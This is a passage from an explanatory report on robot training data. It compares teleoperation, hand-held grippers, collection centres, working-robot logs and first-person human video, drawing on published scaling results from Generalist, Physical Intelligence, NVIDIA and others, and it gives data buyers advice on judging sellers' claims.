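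The video rows in the table use the output of Micro1, a California company whose 4,000 contributors send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month, according to Yang. That is about 40 hours each, consistent with the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. The usable shares come from Rajalingam and Causo, because Yang gives none for Micro1.

| Source | Usable hours per year | Time to reach 876 million hours |
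|---|---|---|
| 1,000 teleoperated robots | 2.4 million | 365 years |
| 1 million teleoperated robots | 2.4 billion | About four months |
| 160,000 hours of video a month, all usable | 1.92 million | 456 years |
| The same video, half usable | 960,000 | 913 years |
| The same video, five minutes usable per hour | 160,000 | 5,475 years |

Even the first row of the table is far beyond current practice. The 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists robot training sets of 10,000 to 20,000 hours for recent leading systems, though one developer reports only "tens of thousands". A thousand robots would collect 20,000 hours in about three working days. A million robots could close the gap in months, but they would need a million operators. The table also assumes that every hour is usable and new.

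Simulation and human video could shorten the time needed to collect enough robot training data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post, sets a target of two trillion tokens, which it converts into 70,000 robot-years after heavily discounting recordings that teach little. It divides this by 1,000 robots, then by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, to get 0.7 years. Dividing by ten twice is too generous, because a robot-year accompanied by ten years of simulation and ten of human video gives 21 years of data, not 100. On that basis, the target would take about 3.3 years. The author expects such a project to cost around a billion dollars.

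### Is language the right yardstick?

Reading speed is a strange basis for estimating how much data robots need. If people read twice as fast, Goldberg's gap would halve, but robots would need just as much data. Goldberg told A3 that the comparison was "somewhat naive" and that he didn't expect the wait to be 100,000 years.

An hour of reading at Goldberg's speed contains about 18,000 tokens. The robot GPT post counts only ten useful tokens per second of robot data, or 36,000 an hour, because successive camera frames are so repetitive. At that rate, the text in Goldberg's estimate corresponds to 438 million robot hours. At Epoch AI's 30 tokens per second, it corresponds to fewer than 150 million. Both rates reduce the number of hours in his estimate, but Goldberg expects the correction to increase it. He thinks robots will need more data than language models because a robot has to choose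 movements for many joints at once, whereas a language model chooses the next word.

The estimated gap between robot data and text depends on the unit used. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot data, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language model's training text. *From Tokens to States* (2026) compares ten trillion text tokens with roughly a billion samples that include actions, a ratio of 10,000 to one. All these comparisons show that robot data is scarce, but a developer cannot use them to work out how much would be enough.

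Robot developers also start from models trained on other data, so the models don't have to learn basics such as what a cup is from robot recordings. Google DeepMind built its robot models on Gemini 2, which had already been trained on language and images. Further training on particular tasks needed as few as 100 demonstrations in some cases, according to The Cognitive Revolution, although the robots were still not reliable enough for mass deployment. V-JEPA 2, the world model discussed earlier, needed less than 62 hours of robot data after training on internet video.

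The robot may still have to learn how the cup behaves in its gripper. *Teach and Grow* (2026) argues that general visual training doesn't automatically teach a model the geometry of a particular robot or the physics of contact. It adds that successful demonstrations seldom include near collisions or unstable grasps. A hundred successful demonstrations may therefore be enough for one task in familiar conditions but still leave out most of what can go wrong.

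The 100,000-year figure is therefore useful mainly as a measure of how little robot data exists. It is a weak forecast of when capable robots will arrive, because it assumes that they will learn from scratch and need as many hours of data as a person would need to read a language model's training text. People learn physical skills in much less time. *the sample efficiency black hole* notes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that most people can learn to teleoperate a robot within hours.

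### Signs of an inflated claim

Some claims are about activity rather than recordings. If a fleet drives 100 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour, its cars are on the road for four million hours. If each car saves only 30 seconds of every hour, the fleet has about 33,000 hours of recordings. The gap is even larger in factories. According to the robot GPT post, more than four million industrial robots were in operation in 2023. Running continuously, they would work 876 million hours in about nine days. But Goldberg writes that industry saves little of the data they produce, partly because most of the robots repeat the same movements.

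Repetition can also make a data source seem to hold more than it does, even when every hour has been saved. Ambi's robots had sorted more than 100 million packages, which Goldberg counts as 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. This is an unusually large record of one kind of job. It could be exactly what a maker of sorting machines needs, but it contains little about folding laundry. A seller should be able to state the number of different tasks, objects, people and places as readily as the number of hours.

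A headline figure may also describe an archive much larger than the part anyone has used. Standard Intelligence says it trained its model on an 11-million-hour dataset, but later explains that it used videos from "a portion" of it. Similarly, Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, or 307 million hours, but told A3 that searching it for people handling objects would produce "millions of hours". If that meant three million, about 1% of YouTube would be relevant.

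If a seller doesn't say what share of the data is usable, the buyer can run the calculation twice, assuming first that half is usable and then that a twelfth is. If the purchase is worthwhile only when half is usable, the buyer should check a random sample before paying.

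## Data from robots

The four main sources of robot data are remote-controlled robots, handheld grippers, buildings set up for collecting data, and robots already doing a job. The dataset that its maker calls the world's largest in robotics came from people using grippers, so a buyer should ask whether a seller's "robot data" comes from a robot.

### Four ways to collect it

Teleoperation recordings match their later use most closely, because the model will control the same arm and nobody has to translate the actions. But collecting them is slow. Goldberg compares the work to puppeteering, and each trial, such as folding a towel, gives a few minutes of data. Generalist, a robotics company that collects its pre-training data another way, says that operators move less fluidly when controlling a robot because they can't feel the object, the controls lag and the view is often poor. A model that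 copies slow demonstrations will be slow too. Teleoperation is therefore best for teaching one robot a particular task, once the model has learned the basics from other data.

People can collect robot training data without a robot by using hand-held grippers. A person squeezes a pair of robot-like fingers to pick things up while a camera on the device records video. Software then works out how the gripper moved between frames and uses that movement as the action in the training data. The devices are cheap enough to send to thousands of homes and workplaces, and the person can work at close to normal speed. Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* describes Generalist's wearable version, called "data hands", which records small movements as well as images.

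The recordings contain no robot joint angles, however, so software has to find angles that put the robot's gripper in the same place. A human arm can also reach some positions that a robot's can't. According to Understanding AI, some companies use gloves or exoskeletons that force the wearer to move like a robot. Grippers suit broad pre-training across many places, especially if the robot will have similar fingers and a camera in a similar position.

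A collection centre puts many robots and operators in one building, where supervisors can keep the equipment consistent and replace a faulty camera the same day. A centre with 100 robots would collect 180,000 hours of data a year if each robot produced six usable hours a day for 300 days. The disadvantage is that its kitchens and shops are usually replicas, and operators may use the same ones for months.

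Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that the Chinese industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect robot data. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China wearing virtual-reality headsets steer humanoid robots that opened fridges, swept up trash and moved pillows. Some of China's data-collection centres have state backing, which can pay for robots and operators before anyone has a product to sell. These centres can also keep recording for a long time before anyone checks whether the data improves a model, so a centre's size alone is weak evidence that its data is valuable.

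Large suppliers often mix these methods. Scale AI's 100,000 hours, for example, include data collected at its San Francisco laboratory and by contributors around the world. Levin (2025), in *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI*, says the company collects data both with robots and from human demonstrations. A buyer should ask how many hours come from each.

| Method | What it records | Speed and cost | When to choose it |
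|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Joint positions, commands, several camera views, sometimes force | At most one hour of data per operator hour, and it occupies a robot | To teach a particular robot a particular task |
| Hand-held grippers | Gripper movement, finger opening, close-up video | Near normal working speed, with cheap equipment | For broad pre-training in many places |
| Collection centre | Usually the same as teleoperation, with consistent equipment | High output, but high fixed costs | For many comparable demonstrations |
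| Working robots | Camera images, movements, results and corrections | Little extra labour, but the robot must already be useful | To find and fix failures in use |

### What ordinary factory robots log

A factory robot's controller typically logs the position of each joint, the torque or current in each motor, the program step being run and any fault codes. The robot often has no camera, because parts arrive in the same position every time and it follows a fixed path. The log therefore contains actions but hardly any observations, so a model can't use it to learn how to look at a part and decide where to move.

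Repetition makes the problem worse. A welding robot with a 60-second cycle makes the same movement 60,000 times in 1,000 hours. A model could predict the next movement almost perfectly by memorising the path, but it wouldn't learn what to do if the part arrived five centimetres to the left. The share of new data in those hours is close to zero, so they add few effective hours.

The same repetition makes the logs useful for maintenance. If a joint needs 8% more torque than it did last month to make the same movement, its gearbox may be wearing out. Fault codes show which step most often stops the line. Torque records can also help engineers match a simulated arm's friction to that of the real one. To produce training data for a general model, a factory should add cameras and save exceptions, such as a crooked part, a failed grasp or a worker's correction, because a few hours of these could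 be more useful than a year of normal cycles.

### Pooling data from different robots

Few laboratories can collect enough data with their own robots, so researchers began to combine their recordings. Open X-Embodiment (2023) was the first large-scale effort to do this. According to Live in the Future, it has about one million recordings from 22 types of robot, contributed by 21 institutions. In the project's first tests, a model trained on the combined data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than methods that five laboratories had developed for their own robots.

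Pooling data from different robots is complicated because one robot may have six joints and another seven. A developer can describe each action as a movement of the gripper, which means much the same on any arm, or keep the joint commands and tell the model which kind of control to use. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained Physical Intelligence's model on both kinds of action and added a label to the instructions to distinguish them. Knowledge of the task, such as how a shirt changes shape when someone lifts a corner, applies across robots, but the best angle for the wrist may be different on every arm.

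Ai and colleagues tested whether a model could fold a shirt using a robot for which it had no folding data. Most of their folding recordings came from small, light arms. They ran the model on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to teleoperate. Ten experienced operators, who had averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt with these arms, tried the same task. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%, although the operators completed slightly more of the task on average (90.9% against 85.6%).

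The model adapted its movements to the heavy arms instead of replaying the old ones. Operators of the light arms had often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model used the heavy arms to grasp it from directly above, which suited their position better. This is good evidence that pooling can transfer a skill, though it comes from the company that built the model. It also suggests that recording demonstrations on light arms and transferring the skill could be a cheaper way to collect data for industrial robots.

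Public robot datasets are still small by commercial standards. Open X-Embodiment and Droid together hold about 5,000 hours, according to Levin. The Shanghai robot maker AgiBot added AgiBot World, which has more than a million recordings of about 100 robots performing 217 tasks. Its makers reported that models pre-trained on it performed 30% better on average than models pre-trained on Open X-Embodiment. So the number of robot types in a dataset is a poor guide to its value if the recordings differ in quality.

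### The largest datasets and their results

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a dataset of 270,000 hours that was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. The recordings came from thousands of homes, warehouses and other workplaces. Generalist attributed them to "data collection devices and robots", but when it announced its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, it said it had pre-trained both models on data from people using wearable devices, without robot data.

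Generalist tested how much the pre-training data helped by training GEN-0 on different amounts of it, then post-training each version on 16 sets of tasks. More pre-training data reduced the error on all 16. The company fitted this formula:

**error = (*D*₀ / *D*)^α**

Here *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences, and *D*₀ and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. With a hypothetical α of 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by about a fifth. Unlike the general scaling law given earlier, this one has no minimum error, so it implies that the error would approach zero as data increased. That is implausible, because people don't make exactly the same movement twice. The formula is safest to use for amounts of data close to those Generalist tested.

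It also predicts the model's error, which is less useful to a buyer who cares about whether the robot finishes the task. The error measures how far the model's next movement is from the one in a recording, and a robot can make a slightly different movement and still close the box. Generalist therefore also ran blind tests on real robots. More pre-training raised the average success rate, even with only 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, needed the full pre-training set and more than 550 hours of task data.

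Smaller models couldn't use so much data. Versions with one billion weights stopped improving early, while those with six and seven billion kept improving. A developer who plans to run a small model on a cheap processor should check whether it can benefit from a very large archive before paying for one.

GEN-1 used more than 500,000 hours and about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pre-training:

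| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results are the best evidence that data from people can teach robots, because GEN-0 differs from its untrained version only in its pre-training. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist also changed the training methods, let the model learn from its own attempts and improved the software that runs it. The company acknowledges that some tasks didn't reach a 99% success rate, and even that rate may be too low for a factory. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, so one failure in 100 means one about every 20 minutes.

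Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tested how little task data a heavily pre-trained model needs. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet. With five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. For short, simple tasks like these, a buyer who can start from such a model may need minutes of recordings rather than hundreds of hours.

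Physical Intelligence has relied more on robots. It trained its first model, π0, on more than 10,000 hours of data from seven robot configurations performing 68 tasks. A later model, π0.5, worked in homes it had not seen in training, but *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently reproduced the results. For π0.7, the company added human video, web data and recordings of earlier models' attempts. The model's success rate was often above 90% on tasks it had seen in training, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or familiar tasks on a new robot.

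### Learning from corrections and failures

Developers can apply the DAgger method described earlier to robots that paying customers are using, so the difficult situations come from the customers' own use. When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator takes over, and the system saves both the mistake and the correction for the next round of training.

Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) combined such corrections with reinforcement learning. A second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed from each situation. If an action led to a better situation than expected, the system marked it as good. The model learned from both good and bad actions, marked as such, and the developers then prompted it to produce good ones. In tests on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the harder tasks and roughly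 halved the failures. People still had to judge the results, step in after mistakes and reset the scene.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Weave compared two versions of the same model, both adapted to its work, but only one of which had Weave's data in its pre-training. With that data, repeated missed grasps were 42% less frequent per load of laundry, and remote staff had to intervene half as often. These are large improvements for a customer, but Weave doesn't say how many loads it tested or how much of the data consisted of corrections. The case shows that data from a job can improve a general model at that job, but not that a laundromat's recordings would help a robot in a kitchen.

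Failures are useful only if the model can distinguish them from successes. Ai and colleagues gave each recording a speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the parts that contained mistakes. They then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, but models trained without them could get worse. Sellers may therefore be discarding useful data if they delete poor demonstrations, or supplying harmful data if they leave them unlabelled.

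Robot owners can now benefit from their own logs without building a general model. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a test version of a service that lets customers upload data and adapt the company's models to their robots.

### Will data solve robotics?

In August 2025, *Science Robotics* published Goldberg's editorial on the 100,000-year data gap and a debate titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or False?" Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that one camp believes data is all robots need, while the other still relies on physics, mathematics and models of the environment.

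Supporters of scale apply Sutton's argument about general learning methods to robotics. They expect learning from data to overtake careful design there, as it did in language, speech recognition and vision. A learned model can also handle things that engineers find hard to describe in equations, such as a crumpled shirt. Goldberg accepts that this approach will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he disagrees with its supporters about how long it will take and what to do in the meantime.

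Goldberg recommends what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. An engineer divides the job into parts, such as finding the package, planning a path and calculating the joint angles that position the gripper. Each part can be tested and replaced separately, and some come with mathematical guarantees. Combined with learning, this can make a robot reliable enough to sell, and the robot then collects data as it works. Ambi's sorting machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps out. The company has used data from these machines to develop a different skill, stacking packages. Goldberg believes that Waymo's robotaxis have improved in a similar way.

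Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this plan has a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot has to be useful before it can collect good data at work, but it probably needs a lot of data to become useful. Pathak concluded that companies must first find a way to collect data without commercial robots.

Engineering solves the problem for jobs like sorting, where the objects vary but the place and the task hardly change. It is less clear how to get from there to a robot that can tidy any kitchen, because no one can yet engineer a useful kitchen robot to start the process. Goldberg's editorial doesn't discuss hand-held grippers, which offer a way around Pathak's objection because they record precise movements without a working robot.

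The evidence since the debate favours the case for scale more than Goldberg expected. The largest teleoperated dataset he cited held about a year of recordings, and Ambi's working robots had collected 22 years, while GEN-1's 500,000 hours amount to 57 years. That is about 1/1,750 of the hours in his estimate, yet it was enough for high success rates on several repetitive tasks. His practical advice has also held up. Weave's robots earn money while people correct their mistakes, as he recommended, although they run on the kind of model the other camp prefers. A company can combine the two approaches by buying or building a broadly trained model, engineering the job around its weaknesses, and saving the corrections.

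### How robot data fails

**Narrow scenes.** If the recordings always show the same action in the same setting, a model may ignore its instructions. Physical Intelligence's data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. Giving a robot the opposite of its usual instruction is a quick test for this problem. More varied data also helps with new tasks. Removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's training data made it much worse at short tasks it hadn't seen, but removing a random fifth reduced performance far less.

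**Operator habits.** If a robot hesitates at the same point in every attempt, the developer should check whether the operators did too, since a model trained by imitation learns their habits as well as their skills. The developer can also leave one operator's recordings out of training and measure the model's error on them. If the error is much higher than on unseen recordings from the other operators, that suggests the model has learned personal styles.

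A camera that has turned one degree out of calibration misplaces an object 60 centimetres away by about a centimetre, which is enough to miss a cup handle. The robot then tends to miss in the same direction each time. If the error is constant throughout the training data, it is harder to notice, because the model may learn to compensate for it and fail only when someone straightens the camera. Operators can catch either error by touching a few marked points with the gripper at the start of each session and saving the result.

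A model may rely on details of its training room, such as the colour of the table or the position of a lamp, and its success rate then falls sharply when the robot moves to another room. Generalist guarded against one form of this problem by having different people collect the pre-training and post-training data in different places. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, but they admit that with such a large dataset it is hard to be sure which tasks are new.

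A buyer should ask for results from a site that supplied no training data, along with the number of attempts. Sixteen successes in 20 attempts is an observed success rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

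## First-person video of people at work

Egocentric video needs even less equipment than hand-held grippers, because the worker wears only a camera and software estimates the hand movements afterwards. It is far more plentiful than robot data but less exact. In all the main experiments of 2026, robots improved with more of this video, though doubling the hours added anywhere from about one percentage point to about ten, depending on the test.

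### From a hand to a gripper

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure, developed largely at NVIDIA. The model follows the design of GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots. The main test robot has 22 movable joints in each hand.

1. A camera on the worker's head records the job at 30 frames per second.
2. Software estimates how the camera moved and locates 21 points on each hand in three dimensions.
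3. The software calculates how far each wrist has moved and turned since the start of a short sequence. If *W*ₜ is the wrist's position and orientation in the room at moment *t*, this movement is *W*₀⁻¹*W*ₜ. Turning the head therefore doesn't look like moving the arm.
4. Another program converts the 21 points into joint angles that the robot's hand can reach.
5. A VLA learns to predict the wrist movements and joint angles from the video and a description of the task.
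6. The team continues training on a small matched set, in which people and a teleoperated robot do 344 tabletop tasks in front of the same cameras. It contains about 50 hours of people and four hours of the robot.
7. The team trains the model on robot demonstrations of the job it will do, usually 100 per task.

A two-fingered gripper needs a simpler conversion. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, reduce each hand to a position, an orientation and one number for how far it is open:

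**openness = (*d* − *d*_closed) / (*d*_open − *d*_closed)**

Here *d* is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and the result stays between 0 and 1. If the tips are 2 centimetres apart when the hand is closed and 10 when it is open, a gap of 6 centimetres gives 0.5. The record does not include the other three fingers.

Most errors occur in the second step. A hand may leave the picture, or the estimated wrist position may jump several centimetres between frames. A buyer can check for these errors by drawing the estimated hand points over a sample of the video and watching whether they stay on the hand.

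### What more hours buy

Zheng and colleagues trained versions of their model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They measured each version's prediction error on 2,000 human recordings it had not seen, and the results fitted this formula almost perfectly:

**error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)**

The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The paper defines *D* as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, and an average squared error is never negative. With *D* in thousands, the error is 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the hours reduces the error by 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.002, so going from 20,000 to 40,000 hours should reduce it by about 14%. The formula must fail eventually, since it gives an error of zero at around three million hours.

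Zheng and colleagues also trained each version on robot demonstrations, leaving out the matched set, and tested it on five tasks, including sorting cards, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of human video to 71% with 20,000. This measure gives partial credit, so picking up the syringe, for example, earns a tenth of the points for that task.

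The matched set let the robot learn a new task from very little robot data. With one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55%. Models that lacked either the matched set or the large human set failed. The shirt result is a little less surprising because the matched set included folding towels.

Ma and colleagues tested a wider range of human video, from 100 to 50,000 hours, in a simulator with 50 tabletop tasks. They used a world-action model, which predicts both the coming video and the robot's actions, and trained every version on the same 50 robot demonstrations per task. In scenes like those in the demonstrations, success stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of human video. With unfamiliar backgrounds and table surfaces, success rose from 49.1% to 73.2% as the hours increased. When the lighting,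 clutter and table height also changed, it rose from 21.5% to 42.9%.

Human video therefore seems most useful for robots that have to work in new surroundings. Trials on a real robot support this. Across four tasks, including folding towels and tidying a desk, pre-training on human video raised the average success rate from 57.5% to 87.5%. After the team changed the tablecloth or the lighting, the model trained without human video succeeded once in 40 attempts, and the model trained with it succeeded 27 times.

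*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, reports a similar trend on real robots. The team pre-trained models on 10% to 100% of EgoLive, its own collection of more than 20,000 hours of video from homes, shops and warehouses, then trained them all on the same robot data. The average score rose from 47.8 to 85.6 on familiar tasks and from 37.6 to 60.2 on unfamiliar variations. With only 10% of the collection, error on unseen human video began to rise again during training, which suggests that the model was memorising its examples. Zheng and colleagues saw the same problem at 1,000 to 2,000 hours, so it is a risk for developers with smaller archives.

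In the largest experiment, Dyna Robotics announced that it had pre-trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of egocentric video. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that models pre-trained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours, then trained on robot data, scored 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively across 14 tasks. This experiment is also the hardest to check, because Dyna designed and scored the tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data. An outside laboratory could repeat part of a separate test that used no robot data, because 27 of its 39 tasks come from a public dataset.

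In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed the same robot data with between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of first-person video. In simulated kitchens, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action (VLA) model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world-action model. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so the VLA model's improvement amounts to 13 more successes and could be due to chance.

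The last column of the table divides each improvement by the number of times the hours doubled.

| Experiment | Hours of human video | Measure | Result | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Task completion on a real robot | 30% to 71% | 9.5 points |
| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | About 2,000 to 20,000 | Score on unfamiliar variations, real robot | 37.6 to 60.2 | 6.8 points |
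| DYNA-2, in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* | 1,000 to 1 million | Dyna's own score on 14 tasks | 20% to 53% | 3.3 points |
| Ma and colleagues, *Open-HumanWAM* | 100 to 50,000 | Success in simulation, unfamiliar backgrounds | 49.1% to 73.2% | 2.7 points |
| Yuan and colleagues, VLA | About 18 to 1,850 | Success in simulated kitchens | 38.3% to 43.8% | 0.8 points |

The top two experiments used partial-credit scoring, which probably explains some of the difference. The kitchen models also had robot data throughout their pre-training, so human video had less to add. A seller can't promise that the gain from one of these tests will carry over to another robot.

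Dyna's score rose by eight points when it went from 1,000 to 10,000 hours, and by another eight when it went from 100,000 to a million. The score is an average, though, and performance on a single task can improve suddenly. The model never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. If that result holds elsewhere, a mid-sized archive may be too small to teach some skills.

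### Human video against robot data, hour for hour

A developer with a fixed budget must also choose between buying human video and buying robot recordings. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained versions of the same world-action model on either human video or robot recordings, using equal amounts of each, from 100 to 5,000 hours. It then trained every version on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations and compared their errors in predicting a robot's actions.

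On tasks in the robot demonstrations, human video and robot data were almost equally good. At 5,000 hours the error was 0.0067 with human video and 0.0071 with robot data. On 25 other tasks, human video reduced the error from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000, while with robot data it stayed at about 0.025 however much the team added. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of human video, since most robot data comes from a limited number of laboratory setups.

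*HumanScale* shows an advantage for human video over robot data only in prediction error. It gives no real-robot results for the model pre-trained on robot data. Its abstract reports real-robot success rates 52.5% and 90% higher "with the same amount of pretraining data", but those figures match a comparison with a model that had no pre-training on either source. That model succeeded 40% of the time with familiar objects and never with new ones, while the model pre-trained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones.

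*Open-HumanWAM*, which shares a lead author with *HumanScale*, later compared task success after pre-training on human video and on robot data, though in simulation. With 100 hours of pre-training, robot data was slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. From 500 hours upwards, human video was better in every setting. At 5,000 hours, success with unfamiliar backgrounds was 52.3% after human video and 45.6% after robot data. With 1,000 hours of human video it was 48.2%, higher than with 5,000 hours of robot data. On that test, human video would be the better purchase for pre-training even at almost five times robot data's price per hour.

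Comparing human video with robot data by the hour favours the video, because people work faster than teleoperated robots and pause less. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, compared with 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data. An hourly comparison is fair to a buyer who pays by the hour, but it means the experiments can't show whether one human demonstration is worth as much as one robot demonstration. Nobody outside this research group has yet confirmed the results.

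### Variety, hand tracking and the type of model

In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma and colleagues also tested how much variety matters by building two series of datasets from the same 5,000-hour collection. In one series, the 100-hour set covered only 62 tasks in 222 places, and variety grew with the hours. In the other, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 places. Success rose more steeply with more hours in the series that started with less variety.

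Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the one that starts with narrow data rises more steeply because it starts lower, which is not a reason to start narrow. The fitted lines suggest that, with unfamiliar backgrounds, results were roughly eight points higher with the varied 100-hour set than with the narrow one. Yuan and colleagues found an even larger effect on prediction error. When all the human video came from EgoDex, a public collection of tabletop tasks, the error in the robot's predicted wrist position was 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as with a similar amount of video from several sources.

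Adding hand tracking to existing video can improve a model more than adding video. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 hours of video without hand-tracking data, and another on the same video with tracking data for about half of it. With unfamiliar backgrounds, the model trained without tracking data succeeded 13.0% of the time, and the one trained with it succeeded 34.8% of the time. In the same design, using ten times as many hours of tracked video raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. A developer with an untracked archive should consider adding hand tracking to it before buying more video.

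Putting the tracks into a common format also helps. One dataset may count upward movement as positive and another as negative, and each may define the axes of the wrist differently. Converting four datasets to the same conventions raised success with unfamiliar backgrounds from 43.2% to 52.2%, without any new recordings.

Studies disagree on whether untracked video helps. In *Open-HumanWAM*, it made little difference even in familiar scenes, where the model succeeded 70.4% of the time with it and 69.5% without any human video. But *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports that training on video alone improved robot performance in another simulated test. *Ego4WAM* used 15,000 hours of video, compared with 1,000 in *Open-HumanWAM*, so untracked video may help only in large amounts.

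*JoyAI-RA 0.5* used reliable hand tracks as action labels and clips without reliable tracks to train a world model with latent actions. Replacing that world model with one that hadn't had this training lowered the score on unfamiliar variations from 75.5 to 46.8. Poorly tracked video is therefore worth keeping if the developer has a method that can use it.

It is less clear which type of model makes better use of human video. Yuan and colleagues conclude that VLAs gain more from extra hours of it, while world-action models do better when it is scarce. They base the first claim on recordings from a real robot, where the error in predicted wrist position fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world-action model. Task success in the simulated kitchens improved by about the same amount for both, and the world-action model was slightly ahead throughout.

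Yuan and colleagues also found that a world-action model benefited little from more human video when they built it on a smaller video model, Wan2.2 with five billion weights. But Ma and colleagues used the same video model and saw steady gains up to 50,000 hours. The two teams used different data, action formats and measures, so either result could depend on the training method. A buyer has no good reason yet to choose a type of model based on how much it is expected to improve with more human video.

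### Fingers, force and touch

The main objection to first-person video is that it omits force and touch and shows a hand unlike the robot's. *EgoStudy* provides the clearest evidence that these limitations matter for fine movements. As Yuan and colleagues added human video, their models got better at predicting where a robot's wrist should go, but not consistently better at predicting how the wrist should turn or where the fingertips should be. The team suspects that hand-tracking errors obscure such small movements, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object.

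*EgoScale* gives more reason for optimism about finger tracks, which it found useful despite their errors. Zheng and colleagues compared models pre-trained with and without finger movements. Those pre-trained only on wrist movements did badly on all the tasks and often gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. The two findings may be compatible, because Zheng and colleagues had more than ten times as much video and tested whole tasks on a real robot. Before testing, they also trained the models on robot demonstrations, which could correct the details.

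The method also worked on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had quite different, three-fingered hands. After pre-training on human video and training on a small amount of data from the G1, the success rate on two tasks was more than 30 percentage points higher than without the human video. So the robot's hand doesn't have to resemble a human one if some of the training data comes from that robot.

Training on human video and robot data together is the best-tested answer to the objection. Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data and tested the resulting model on 20 real-robot tasks without further training. Average success rose by about half, from 20.0% to 30.5%, but the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

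Gloves can record touch more directly, but the ones in *EgoScale* recorded the pose of the hand, which doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed. Some developers have begun to add touch data. Ma and colleagues cite Being-H0.8, a model that learns to predict touch as well as video. None of the gains in the table above depended on recorded force, so they don't show how much it would add. For a job such as pushing in a connector, where success depends on pressure, a developer should treat human video as preparation and keep part of the budget for robot demonstrations.

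Camera position can also cause a mismatch, because many robots have cameras on their wrists but most egocentric video is filmed from the head. In one of the designs in *Open-HumanWAM*, adding wrist cameras at the robot stage reduced success with unfamiliar backgrounds from 46.1% to about 33%. Another design lost only 2.5 points, and recovered most of that after training on about 1,000 hours of human video from both head and wrist cameras. A small set of such video may usefully supplement a large archive of head-camera video.

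### Supply and price

First-person video is already much more abundant than robot data. *HumanScale* puts all public robot recordings at about 20,000 hours. Egocentric-100K, a single public dataset, has 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers. HumanNet, gathered from the web, has a million hours, more than 800,000 of them first-person.

Companies can also commission new recordings quickly. At 160,000 hours a month, micro1 would collect a million hours in just over six months. Dyna describes ten million hours as its next goal, which would take micro1 more than five years at that rate. Both calculations use raw hours and assume that the workers being filmed have agreed to this use (see the later section on permission).

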